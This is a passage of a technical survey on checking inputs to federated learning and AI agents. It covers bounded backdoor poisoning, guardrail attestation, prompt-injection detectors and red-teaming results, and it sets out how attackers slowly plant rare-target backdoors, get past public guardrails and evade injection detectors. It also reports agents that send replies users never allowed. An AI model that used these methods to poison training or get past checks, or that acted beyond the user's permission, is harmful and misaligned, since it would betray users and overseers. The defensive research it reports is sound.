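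Prio keeps inputs private if at least one server is honest, but its proofs are sound only if every server is. Most federated learning uses a single server, so *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has the clients check each other's proofs under the server's supervision. It removes invalid updates and works as long as fewer than a third of the clients are malicious. In the paper's tests, the chance of accepting an invalid update was about one in a trillion.

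Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compressed each update to 1,000 numbers before checking it, to reduce computation. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, a round took 2.4 seconds for a small model that reads handwritten digits, and the model became as accurate as one trained without poison. For a larger model with 273,000 parameters, they compressed updates to 10,000 numbers. A round then took 20.5 seconds, and accuracy fell by about 7%.

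They say the public rule "defines a syntax for the inputs". This is a good description because the rule defines which lists of numbers are valid, as a schema does for payment messages.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) concentrated on size limits, for which efficient proofs already existed. One version of ACORN (Bell and colleagues, 2023) also removes the contributions of malicious clients. For 1,000 clients, this version needs 9 to 13 rounds of messages to compute a single total, according to *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025). Armadillo always needs three, which saves a lot of time because the server has to wait for slow phones and laptops to reply in each round. Each Armadillo client does about 1.6 times as much computing as in ACORN.

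Ma and colleagues state that malicious clients can affect the total only by "misreporting their private inputs in a pre-defined legitimate range". Newer systems have made the proof more efficient, but a dishonest client can still misreport within the range.

### What an attacker can do within the bound

Without a bound on the size of updates, one dishonest company among the 100 could move the average as far as it liked. For example, it could move the average by 5 by sending an update of size 500. With a bound of 1, it can move the average by at most 1/100, or 0.01, in a round. In general, with a bound of *B*, *m* attackers among *n* clients can move the average by at most *mB/n* in a round.

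But the attacker can push in the same direction every round, with each update obeying the rule and carrying a valid proof. After 500 rounds, pushes of 0.01 add up to 5, as much as the single huge update would have achieved.

The attacker's updates add up only if the other 99 companies' updates don't cancel them out. If the attacker tries to make the model accept every invoice that lacks an order number, the other companies' updates will counteract the change, because they have many such invoices. But if it wants the model to accept any invoice in the name of one small haulage firm that nobody else deals with, the others have no data that would correct the model.

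*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found that limiting the size of updates considerably reduced the success of the backdoor attacks known at the time. It also suggested that an attacker who could take part in several rounds might find a better strategy within the limit.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses rare inputs. In one experiment, the attacker taught an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The original training set had no pictures of Southwest planes, so honest clients had little data to correct the error. Across five image and text tasks, such attacks worked when 0.5–1% of the clients were malicious. They also worked despite limits on the size of updates. Attackers who took part less often could still plant the behaviour gradually if training went on long enough.

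Lycklama and colleagues compared common and rare targets. They trained one model on handwritten digits and another on small photographs, and the attacker controlled one of the 30 or 40 clients in each round. The common targets were ordinary sevens, to be read as ones, and green cars, to be labeled as birds. The rare targets were sevens written in a European style and the Southwest planes.

Without a bound, one client could plant the common backdoors in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. The researchers then set the bound at 1.5 times the median update size.

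| Target | Attack in a single round, with the bound | Attack in every round, with the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Common inputs | Fails | Success stays below 10% |
| Rare inputs | Fails | Success reaches 50% after 75 rounds (digits) or 500 rounds (photographs) |

An attacker can also make a common input rare by adding a trigger to it. When Lycklama and colleagues added a small pixel pattern to common images, the attack succeeded on these too, because no honest client had images with that pattern. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack that adjusts the trigger during training so that honest updates barely weaken the backdoor, and reports that the attack performed well against six defences.

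A tighter bound on update size would slow the attacker down, but it would also slow honest training. Such a bound relies on the assumption that backdoor updates are much larger than benign ones, which *MARS* (2025) describes. The attack in *FTA* (2023) needs only small updates, and limiting update size affected it less than it affected the other attacks in the same tests.

Lycklama and colleagues still consider the bound very useful. In a large system that picks clients at random, they estimate that an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients to take part often enough, which could mean hundreds of thousands of devices. This argument is strong for a model that learns from people's phones but much weaker for the 100 companies, because every company takes part in every round and one dishonest company is already 1% of the clients.

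### Rules that compare updates

Other predicates check whether an update resembles what honest clients would send. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested three of these besides the size limit. Two compare the update with one computed on clean public data, and the third compares its direction with the last change to the shared model. *SLVR* (2025) instead measures how the updated model performs on other clients' private validation data. This could expose an update that damages the model generally, but it would probably miss the haulage firm, since the other companies have no invoices from it to test on.

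Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … ) / (‖u‖₂ × ‖v‖₂)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. The server computes the similarity between each client's contribution and the sum of all contributions, excludes those that score below a threshold, and averages the rest. It then proves to clients and outside auditors that it computed the similarities, exclusions and average correctly, so it cannot secretly exclude a client whose contribution meets the threshold.

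The public proofs do not reveal which clients the server excluded, or how many, so an attacker cannot learn from them that its update failed and adjust the next one to stay just inside the threshold. The server sees every update, so companies that distrust it would still want secure aggregation. In tests with several poisoning attacks, accuracy fell by less than 4% on average, and the proofs took minutes.

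An attacker could also pass this rule every round and still shift the average gradually. Suppose the honest updates point in the direction (1, 0), and the attacker sends (0.9, 0.3). The attacker's update has a size of about 0.95, and its cosine similarity to the honest updates is 0.9/√0.9, also about 0.95. It passes a similarity threshold of 0.9 and a size limit of 1, but moves the average of 100 clients by 0.003 a round in the second direction. After 500 rounds, that could add up to 1.5. This example is hypothetical, and Lesaignoux and colleagues found that the rule works well against the attacks they tested.

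Stricter comparison rules can also exclude honest clients. Wang and colleagues tested Krum, a method that accepts only the update closest to the others. They gave one honest client 588 correctly labelled pictures of WOW Airlines planes, which no other client had. Krum kept out the attacker, but it also rejected the honest client for being too different, and the finished model recognised WOW planes poorly. In another test, Krum never selected a client with pictures of Southwest planes, whether the labels were right or wrong.

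If one honest company did business with the small haulage firm, that company's updates could correct what the attacker had taught the model. But a rule like Krum might well exclude those updates, because the company's data would be unusual.

### Signatures and other proofs of origin

P can also be a rule about where an input came from, such as "the signature on this message is valid under the supplier's key". This check is fast and reliable, but a correctly signed message can still be false.

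Email already works this way under a standard called DKIM. The sender's mail server signs the body and selected headers of each message, and the receiver checks the signature using a public key from the sending domain's DNS records. In the invoice case, the thief had taken over the supplier's account, so the supplier's server signed the fraudulent email. The signature was genuine, so a longer key or a better algorithm would not have helped.

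Signed software packages have the same weakness. The SolarWinds attack showed that an attacker inside the publisher's systems can get a genuine signature on a harmful version.

Content credentials are signed records that a camera or editing program attaches to an image, video or document. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity defines them in its C2PA standard. Each record contains a hash of the content and can list the device or program that made the file and any later edits. Suppose the thief prints a letter on the supplier's letterhead with the new bank details and photographs it. The credentials can correctly show that a certain camera took the picture and that nobody edited it afterwards, but the letter is still a forgery. Missing credentials are also weak evidence of forgery, because many programs never add them and others remove them.

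Proving what a website served is harder. An ordinary secure connection proves a page's origin only to the visitor, because the visitor and the website share the keys that protect the page, and the visitor could use them to forge one. Protocols such as TLSNotary divide the visitor's keys between the visitor and a third party, so that neither can forge a page alone. The visitor can then prove a fact about the page, such as that a bank balance exceeds a certain amount, without revealing the rest.

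| Proof of origin | What a pass establishes | What the thief could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Email signature | The supplier's mail server signed this text | Send the false claim from the supplier's account |
| Signed package | Someone with the publisher's key or account released this file | Publish a harmful version from a hijacked account |
| Content credentials | This device or program made the file, with these edits | Photograph a forged letter |
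| Proof of a web page | This site served this page | Prove that the new account exists |

A proof of origin helps less if the attacker controls the origin. Suppose the company accepted new bank details only with a proof that the bank's own website names the supplier as the account holder. An account in the thief's own name would fail this check. The thief would have to open one in the supplier's name, and banks check the identity of new customers. The company could also require a signature from a key that the supplier's finance director keeps on a smart card. Someone who had only broken into the mailbox could not produce that signature.

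In Kim and colleagues' notation, the email signature adds to Φ(A) the assertion that the supplier's server sent the message. The smart card adds the assertion that the director's card signed the change. The second assertion is much closer to the requirement that the supplier asked for the change, although the director could still sign by mistake or after being deceived. Using smart cards also means that suppliers must have them and that a staff member must deal with suppliers who lose them.

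### Rules about meaning

A program can check a size limit or a signature with simple arithmetic, but many useful rules can't be checked this way. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) point out that the usual cryptographic methods for computing on secret data can handle comparisons, thresholds and exact matches. They give the example of deciding whether the symptoms in a confidential medical note are consistent with stable angina, which requires a program to interpret the note. They therefore run a language model in an isolated hardware environment and use attestation to show which program ran.

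They also mention πCreds, a system that runs a language model in such an environment on authenticated text and issues a statement about what the text means. A company could use this approach to learn that a supplier's genuine email announces a change of bank details, without reading the rest of the correspondence. The statement would also be correct for the thief's email, because that email is authentic and does announce a change of bank details.

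### Proof-of-Guardrail

The company has in mind a rule closer to "this input is harmless", so a designer might use a detector as P, with P(x) = 1 whenever the detector labels x as benign. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that proves a guardrail ran when an agent produced a response.

The attacker in the threat model is the agent's developer, who offers the agent as an online service, such as a bot on a messaging platform, and claims that a certain public guardrail checks everything the agent does. The developer might have left the guardrail out to save money, set it up wrongly or changed its code. Users cannot check the claim by inspecting the whole system, because the developer wants to keep the agent's instructions secret.

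Jin and colleagues solve this with hardware attestation, in these steps:

1. The developer puts the guardrail and its settings into an open-source wrapper program. All of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls have to pass through the wrapper.
2. The isolated environment loads the wrapper and records a hash of it.
3. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent. The hash does not cover the agent, which stays secret.
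4. When a user sends a message x, the agent produces a response r under the guardrail's supervision.
5. The environment signs a document that contains the hash of the wrapper and a hash of x and r together.
6. The user checks the signature, compares the first hash with one computed from the public code, and compares the second with the message and response in the chat.

The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on GPT-5.1 in an isolated environment from Amazon Web Services (AWS). They tried to cheat by changing a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the signed document 100 times, and the response shown to the user 100 times. The checks caught every attempt.

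The guardrail and the agent took 25–38% longer inside the isolated environment than outside it. One guardrail's average time to check a message rose from 421 to 547 milliseconds. Producing the signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The rented machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, or under five dollars a day, instead of about 1 cent an hour. This 18.5-fold increase was mainly because the isolated environment has to keep the whole system in memory.

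The proof has two limits. First, in the chatbot version, the signed hash covers the response but not the user's message, so a valid document shows that the answer passed through the guardrail but not which question it answered. Second, the guardrail's language model ran outside the isolated environment. The wrapper sent each text to an outside service and used the label it returned. The attestation shows that the wrapper made this call, but users have to trust the service to run the right model. Jin and colleagues leave that decision to them.

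### What the guardrail missed

Jin and colleagues also measured the accuracy of their two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and Loki. Llama Guard 3 is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. They tested it on ToxicChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Loki extracts the factual claims from a response and searches the web to check them.

| Guardrail | Recall on bad items | Bad items missed, per 1,000 | Good items flagged, per 1,000 |
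|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (unsafe content) | 0.54 | 460 | 110 |
| Loki (false claims) | 0.81 | 190 | 390 |

Of 1,000 unsafe items, about 460 would therefore pass Llama Guard 3, each with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. Of the test items it labelled safe, 13% were unsafe, so a user who took the proof as a sign of safety would have been wrong that often. These figures come from one collection of conversations, and other guardrails may do better. However, the proof would be equally valid for a guardrail that approved everything.

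A dishonest developer can study the guardrail to find harmful responses that it accepts, rather than rely on chance errors, because the guardrail's code must be public for users to compare the hash. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users after its developer has found a way past the guardrail, with a genuine proof attached to every misleading answer. They warn that proof-of-guardrail "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

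The secret agent is another weak point. If it could run commands inside the isolated environment, it might bypass the guardrail without changing the hash. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only text instructions from the developer, not executable code.

Their remedy for the guardrail itself is for users to demand proofs only for guardrails that count as best practice. Researchers and developers would decide together which ones qualify, using published research, shared benchmarks and the results of deliberate attacks. Most users cannot judge a guardrail from its code, so they would rely on that decision.

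This would stop developers from advertising a proof for a useless guardrail and let honest developers show that they use a good one. A developer could still practise getting past the approved guardrail in private. If most agents used the same few guardrails, a method that got past one would work on many agents.

Neither tested guardrail is suited to the thief's email. The email contains no threats or insults for Llama Guard 3 to detect, and a web search is unlikely to show whether a supplier has changed banks. The company could attach a valid proof from each guardrail to the payment and still send the money to the thief.

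## Detectors that judge what an input means

Guardrails and other detectors differ in how they classify inputs and in what information they use. Some receive only the outside text, such as a supplier's email. Others receive the whole conversation, the model's internal activations as it processes the text, or the agent's planned action together with the user's request.

### Small trained classifiers

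A common design is a small language model that sorts text into two classes. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is one example. To build such a classifier, developers collect texts with and without prompt injections, label them, and train the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. It then works in three steps:

1. Before the agent reads an email, web page or tool result, the software passes the text to the classifier.
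2. The classifier returns a score, usually between 0 and 1.
3. The software blocks the text if the score is above a threshold.

Lowering the threshold raises recall, but also the false-positive rate.

The design takes little compute because the classifier is small and processes each text once. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed an agent running on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The agent took 3.5 to 7.7 seconds per task, depending on the kind of task, and 4.2 to 8.8 seconds when Prompt Guard checked what it read.

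A classifier learns what attacks look like only from its training examples. Dingeto and Leeney (2026) point out in *AgentRedBench* that open-source guardrails learn mainly from chat-style text, whereas agents read what tools such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira return. A customer record looks nothing like a chat message, so a guardrail that works well on chats may not work well on tool output.

### A language model as judge

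A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a text contains an attack. The software puts the text and the question into a prompt, and the model answers yes or no, often with a reason. The model needs no special training and can follow a written policy. If the prompt includes the user's request, the model can also take into account what the user authorised. This method requires an extra model call for every text.

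*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) describes several weaknesses of this design. Judges often do worse, and raise more false alarms, on kinds of text they were not tested on. A judge is also a language model reading the attacker's words, so those words can influence its verdict. And because the verdict usually covers a whole document, a correct alarm about one malicious sentence in a 50-page financial report can block the user from reading any of it.

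Datta and colleagues' own system works on single sentences to avoid this loss. A small model estimates whether each sentence supports, contradicts or has nothing to do with the user's request and the neighbouring sentences. The system then removes only the passages that don't fit. In their own tests, this reduced the success rate of attacks to almost zero. But a sentence about a supplier's new bank details fits a request to pay that supplier, so the system would probably keep it.

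### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test uses a model's weakness for prompt injection to detect it. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, explain the steps:

1. The software picks a random string, such as DGDSGNH, as a secret key.
2. It tells a separate detection model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the email.
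3. If the model returns the key, the email passes. If it returns something else, it has probably followed an instruction in the email, so the software blocks the email.

The detection model has no access to payments or records, so it can follow an attacker's instruction without doing damage. DataSentinel, a 2025 version of the test, trains this model to be unusually likely to follow injected instructions, so that even a weak injection makes it leave out the key. Its detection was almost perfect against the attacks known at the time. Choudhary and colleagues found that attackers who knew about such tests could evade them, reducing detection rates to as low as 1.5%.

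The test is also slow. In measurements by He and colleagues, an agent took an average of 43.8 seconds per office task with DataSentinel and 4.4 seconds without it. The test detects only instructions, so it would probably miss the thief's false claim about new bank details.

### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple detector that uses these numbers to judge the text. It multiplies each activation *a* by a weight *w* it learned in training, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and converts the total *z* into a probability *p*:

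z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A total of 0 means a 50% probability that the text is harmful, and a total of 2 means 88%.

The probe adds almost no computation because the model produces the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model with a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe takes about 377,000 operations per token and the classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. But the probe needs access to the activations, which a company that uses another company's model over the internet usually doesn't have.

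In one of two changes to the usual training method, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic average the totals over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. For instance, if one token has a total of 8 and the other fifteen have −2, the average is −1.375, which gives a probability of only 20%.

They also changed how the probe's errors are penalised during training. Each training conversation has a single label, so when a conversation labelled harmful begins harmlessly, ordinary training penalises the probe for judging that beginning correctly. Their method gives most weight to the places where the probe is most confident that the text is harmful, so the probe doesn't have to flag the conversation before the harmful part appears. In their tests, leaving out either change made the probe miss more attacks.

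### Constitutional Classifiers++

In its work on constitutional classifiers, Anthropic combined a probe with a larger classifier to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers use a "constitution", a written set of rules, to generate training examples. The user is the attacker in this setting, so refusing the whole request is a good outcome.

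The original system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), needed 23.7% more compute than the model alone. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, which Anthropic describes as refusals of harmless queries.

The new version runs in two stages. The probe monitors every request and response while the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The final score is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's score and 0.45 on the classifier's. Combining the two works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

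Anthropic ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. At those rates, a million queries would lead to about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. Some of those refusals could be correct, so if almost all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%.

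Cunningham and colleagues also recruited people to attack this system and three others. The testers looked for methods that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing, relative to the previous generation | Queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
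|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the request and response together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Two stages without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Two stages with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The saving in computing is clear, but the robustness ranking is less certain. If attackers had found a second vulnerability in the newest system, its vulnerability rate would have been higher than those of the two systems above it. Still, about 1,700 hours of attacks produced no method that worked on all eight questions.

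The narrow subject probably makes detection easier, because a conversation about making a nerve agent, unlike the thief's email, contains most of the evidence a detector needs, and almost nobody has a good reason to make such a request.

### Comparing the planned action with the user's task

A detector can judge the action an agent is about to take because of a text, rather than the text itself. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request masked. If the agent plans the same tool call even with the request masked, the outside text probably caused it. In He and colleagues' tests, MELON used 40–58% more tokens than the agent alone and took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

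He et al. train the agent to make the comparison itself. Before acting, it checks in its written reasoning whether the latest outside text contains an instruction or tries to change the task. It then checks whether every planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. Outside text may supply data for that goal but may not authorise a new one.

The outcome in the invoice case depends on how the clerk worded the task. If the clerk asked for payments "to the accounts on file", a payment to a new account goes beyond the request, and a careful comparison would catch it. If the clerk only wrote "Pay this week's invoices", the thief's payment could pass, because paying the supplier serves an authorised goal and the account number looks like data for that goal.

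The times below come from He and colleagues' measurements with Qwen3-4B. They did not time a judge or a probe.

| Design | What it receives | What it returns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier (Prompt Guard) | The outside text | A score | 0.7–1.1 seconds more per task |
| Language model as judge | The text and, if the developer wishes, the user's request | A verdict, often with a reason | One more model call per text |
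| Known-answer test (DataSentinel) | The outside text | The secret key, or something else | 12–39 seconds more per task |
| Activation probe | The model's activations | A score as the text unfolds | Almost no extra computing |
| Second run (MELON) | The outside text and the agent's earlier steps | A match or mismatch between planned actions | 5–14 seconds more per task |
| Check in the agent's reasoning (PIPETTE) | The user's request, the text and the planned action | Written reasoning, then an action | From 0.5 seconds less to 0.6 seconds more per task |

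### Rare attacks and false alarms

A detector with good scores can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 email in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If a company receives a million emails, about 100 are malicious. The detector flags about 95 of those and about 10,000 harmless emails, so about 99% of its alarms are false.

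| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Benign emails | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All emails | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are right. If staff spent five minutes checking each alarm, they would need about 840 hours to find those 95 attacks. If the software deleted every flagged email instead, it would delete 9,999 honest ones.

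In general, if *r* is the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *m* the share of emails that are malicious, the share of alarms that are right is

rm / (rm + f(1 − m))

Better recall would barely help. Even with 100% recall, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct. The false-positive rate matters much more because it applies to almost a million emails. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one benign email in 10,500. At 0.05%, roughly the rate of Anthropic's system on its very different task, about 16% would be correct.

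A false-positive rate of 1% is already much lower than the 11% that Jin and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3.

Benchmarks can hide the problem because attacks often make up a much larger share of them than of real mail. If half the emails in a test were malicious, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A company therefore has to measure false positives on its own mail. It can also use a detector that takes little compute only to select emails for a more careful check, as Anthropic does with its probe.

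### Two emails that differ in one clause

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested detectors on emails that contain no obvious attack. They wrote 4,200 pairs of professional emails to a user whose assistant can send replies. The emails in each pair differ in one clause. In one pair about a supplier contract, one email claims that company policy has already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other only mentions that an automatic reply would be fine.

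The researchers ran Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 on all 8,400 emails, and counted the emails that claimed authority as the ones to detect. They measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random email that claims authority scores higher than a random email that doesn't. For example, if two emails that claim authority score 0.7 and 0.2, and two neutral ones score 0.4 and 0.1, the email that claims authority scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

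Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59, so both performed close to chance. This is unsurprising, since the emails contain none of the phrases typical of an injection, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.

The classifiers also received only the email, not the user's request, although in this experiment the request alone determines whether the assistant should reply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested every email under two conditions. In the restrictive condition, the user asks only for a summary of the emails, so the assistant should not reply to either version. In the permissive condition, the user asks it to read the emails and confirm receipt, so it should reply to both. Even a classifier with a perfect AUROC of 1 would have had no information about which condition applied.

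The researchers then tested two models as the assistant. SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama-3.3-70B with extra training to resist prompt injection. The percentages show how often each model sent a reply.

| Delegation and email | Correct rate | Llama-3.3-70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive, neutral email | 0% | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Restrictive, email claims authority | 0% | 54.0% | 88.2% |
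| Permissive, neutral email | About 100% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Permissive, email claims authority | About 100% | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim of authority added only three or four percentage points. The larger problem was that both models often replied when the user had asked only for a summary, and the safety training made this much worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught the model to resist typical injection phrases without improving its judgement of what the user allowed. The training may also have been based on the assumption that an agent should never act on outside text, which conflicts with instructions that permit some actions.

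On a separate set of 4,300 emails with injections written by people, neither model sent anything. But when asked to report suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. A company that relied on the assistant's warnings would have learned of far fewer attacks after the safety training.

These results cover one training method and one base model, and newer models do much better on the same kind of email. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a reply in 0.67% of 150 sampled restrictive cases, although it failed far more often when an attacker could keep revising the email.

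Newer models still have trouble working out what a user has allowed. In another test by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a colleague's email asked for an internal task the user had authorised, such as creating a ticket, and a message to someone outside the company, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. This suggests that stating the user's limits clearly can help more than improving how the model interprets the email.

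### Detectors on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, shows how detectors affect both an agent's work and its safety. It has 97 user tasks set in simulated versions of an office, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each attack test combines a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as a transfer of money, and places the attacker's text in something the agent reads while working. A program checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

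He and colleagues tried five attacks with fixed wording on 420 such combinations. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B:

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard, another small classifier | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% |
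| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

Prompt Guard's average doesn't show how much its performance varied between attacks. It stopped every attack of two familiar kinds, including the kind that orders the model to ignore earlier instructions. But it only reduced the success rate of an attack that exploits knowledge of the agent's tools from 41.9% to 31.2%. A company that tested it only with familiar phrases would have overestimated how well it was protected.

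All three detectors also reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack, because the software discards a flagged text along with any information the agent needs from it. Under one attack, Prompt Guard reduced the attacker's success rate to 0.2%, but the agent completed only 16.2% of the users' tasks. Blocking a whole email is reasonable if the user doesn't need it, but if it contains an invoice the user wants to pay, the attacker has still disrupted the company's work.

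PIPETTE's lead calls for some caution because He and colleagues trained it on tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark that extends AgentDojo. The tasks differ, but the two benchmarks share tools for email, calendars, banking and files, and some of the attackers' goals are similar. Attacks also succeeded more often against MELON and PIGuard on a second benchmark than on AgentDojo, so results from a single benchmark are a weak basis for choosing a defence.

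### More training attacks, weaker defence

Developers often look for successful attacks on their own model and then train it to resist them, but He and colleagues found that more attacks do not always make this training better.

Two automatic attack systems, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each train a language model to write prompt injections and reward it when one succeeds. On 560 practice tasks with Qwen3-4B, PISmith hijacked the agent at least once on 68.8% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.4%. PISmith also collected more successful attacks, 7,132 compared with 4,282. With Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was small: PISmith collected 1,783 and RL-Hammer 1,671.

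The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. With imitation, the model learns to copy what it would have done without the attack. With reinforcement learning, it receives a reward if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They then attacked the trained models in three new ways on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked, and it also includes PIPETTE's own collection of attacks.

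| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |

PISmith's larger collection gave a weaker defence in three of the four setups. But two of those differences were only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance, and only the difference between 11 and 19 is large.

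The 40 tasks are also a hard test because He and colleagues chose ones on which simple attacks had already succeeded against an undefended Qwen3-4B. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* recommends reading the numbers as a stress test on known weak spots. The numbers don't show how often attacks would succeed on ordinary tasks.

He and colleagues attribute the weaker defence partly to repetition. Once an attack system finds a trick that works, such as a claim that the user's task is already finished, it earns rewards by repeating the trick in new words. Both systems' rules for encouraging variety measure differences in text, which the systems can produce without finding a new trick. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist that trick and little else.

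PIPETTE therefore rewards its attack system for varying its methods. A language model describes how each successful attack redirected the agent. The software reduces these descriptions to 32 basic strategies, which it updates every 25 training steps. Another language model rates how well the known strategies explain each new attack, and the attack system earns an extra reward if the attack succeeds and the rating is low.

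PIPETTE's collection of attacks was the largest of the three for both models, with 8,299 for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama. It also gave the best defence in every setup, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. Variety is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is incomplete. He and colleagues have not checked the language model's ratings against human judgement, and they don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

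An agent can also become harder to hijack by doing less. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary user tasks Llama completed from 40.2% to 15.5%, which may partly explain why few of its tasks were hijacked. With the full PIPETTE method, which adds the checks on each planned action and a reward for individual tokens, Llama completed 41.2% of ordinary user tasks.

He and colleagues tested these additions separately on Qwen3-4B, against an attack that imitates the format of a conversation. Reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks reduced the attack's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the checks reduced it further to 2.4%, but their main benefit was to raise the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.5% to 56.9%.

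### Attackers who keep trying

Attacks with fixed wording are a weak test, because a real attacker can reword an attack that fails. Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that adaptive attackers defeat most published detectors. The same concern applies to agents trained to resist attacks.

He and colleagues let an attacking model revise each injection up to 248 times on the 40 difficult tasks. This model could see everything the agent did. The table compares agents with no added defence, with an earlier kind of defensive training, and with PIPETTE.

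| Model | No added defence | Earlier defensive training | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 (Meta-SecAlign) | 1 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 40 | 12 of 40 (SecOPD) | 2 of 40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 of 40 | Not applicable | 4 of 40 |

OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to give trusted instructions priority, but attacks still hijacked 37 of its tasks. PIPETTE greatly reduced the number of hijacked tasks for every model. However, the attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, and He and colleagues expect that a larger budget might break more tasks.

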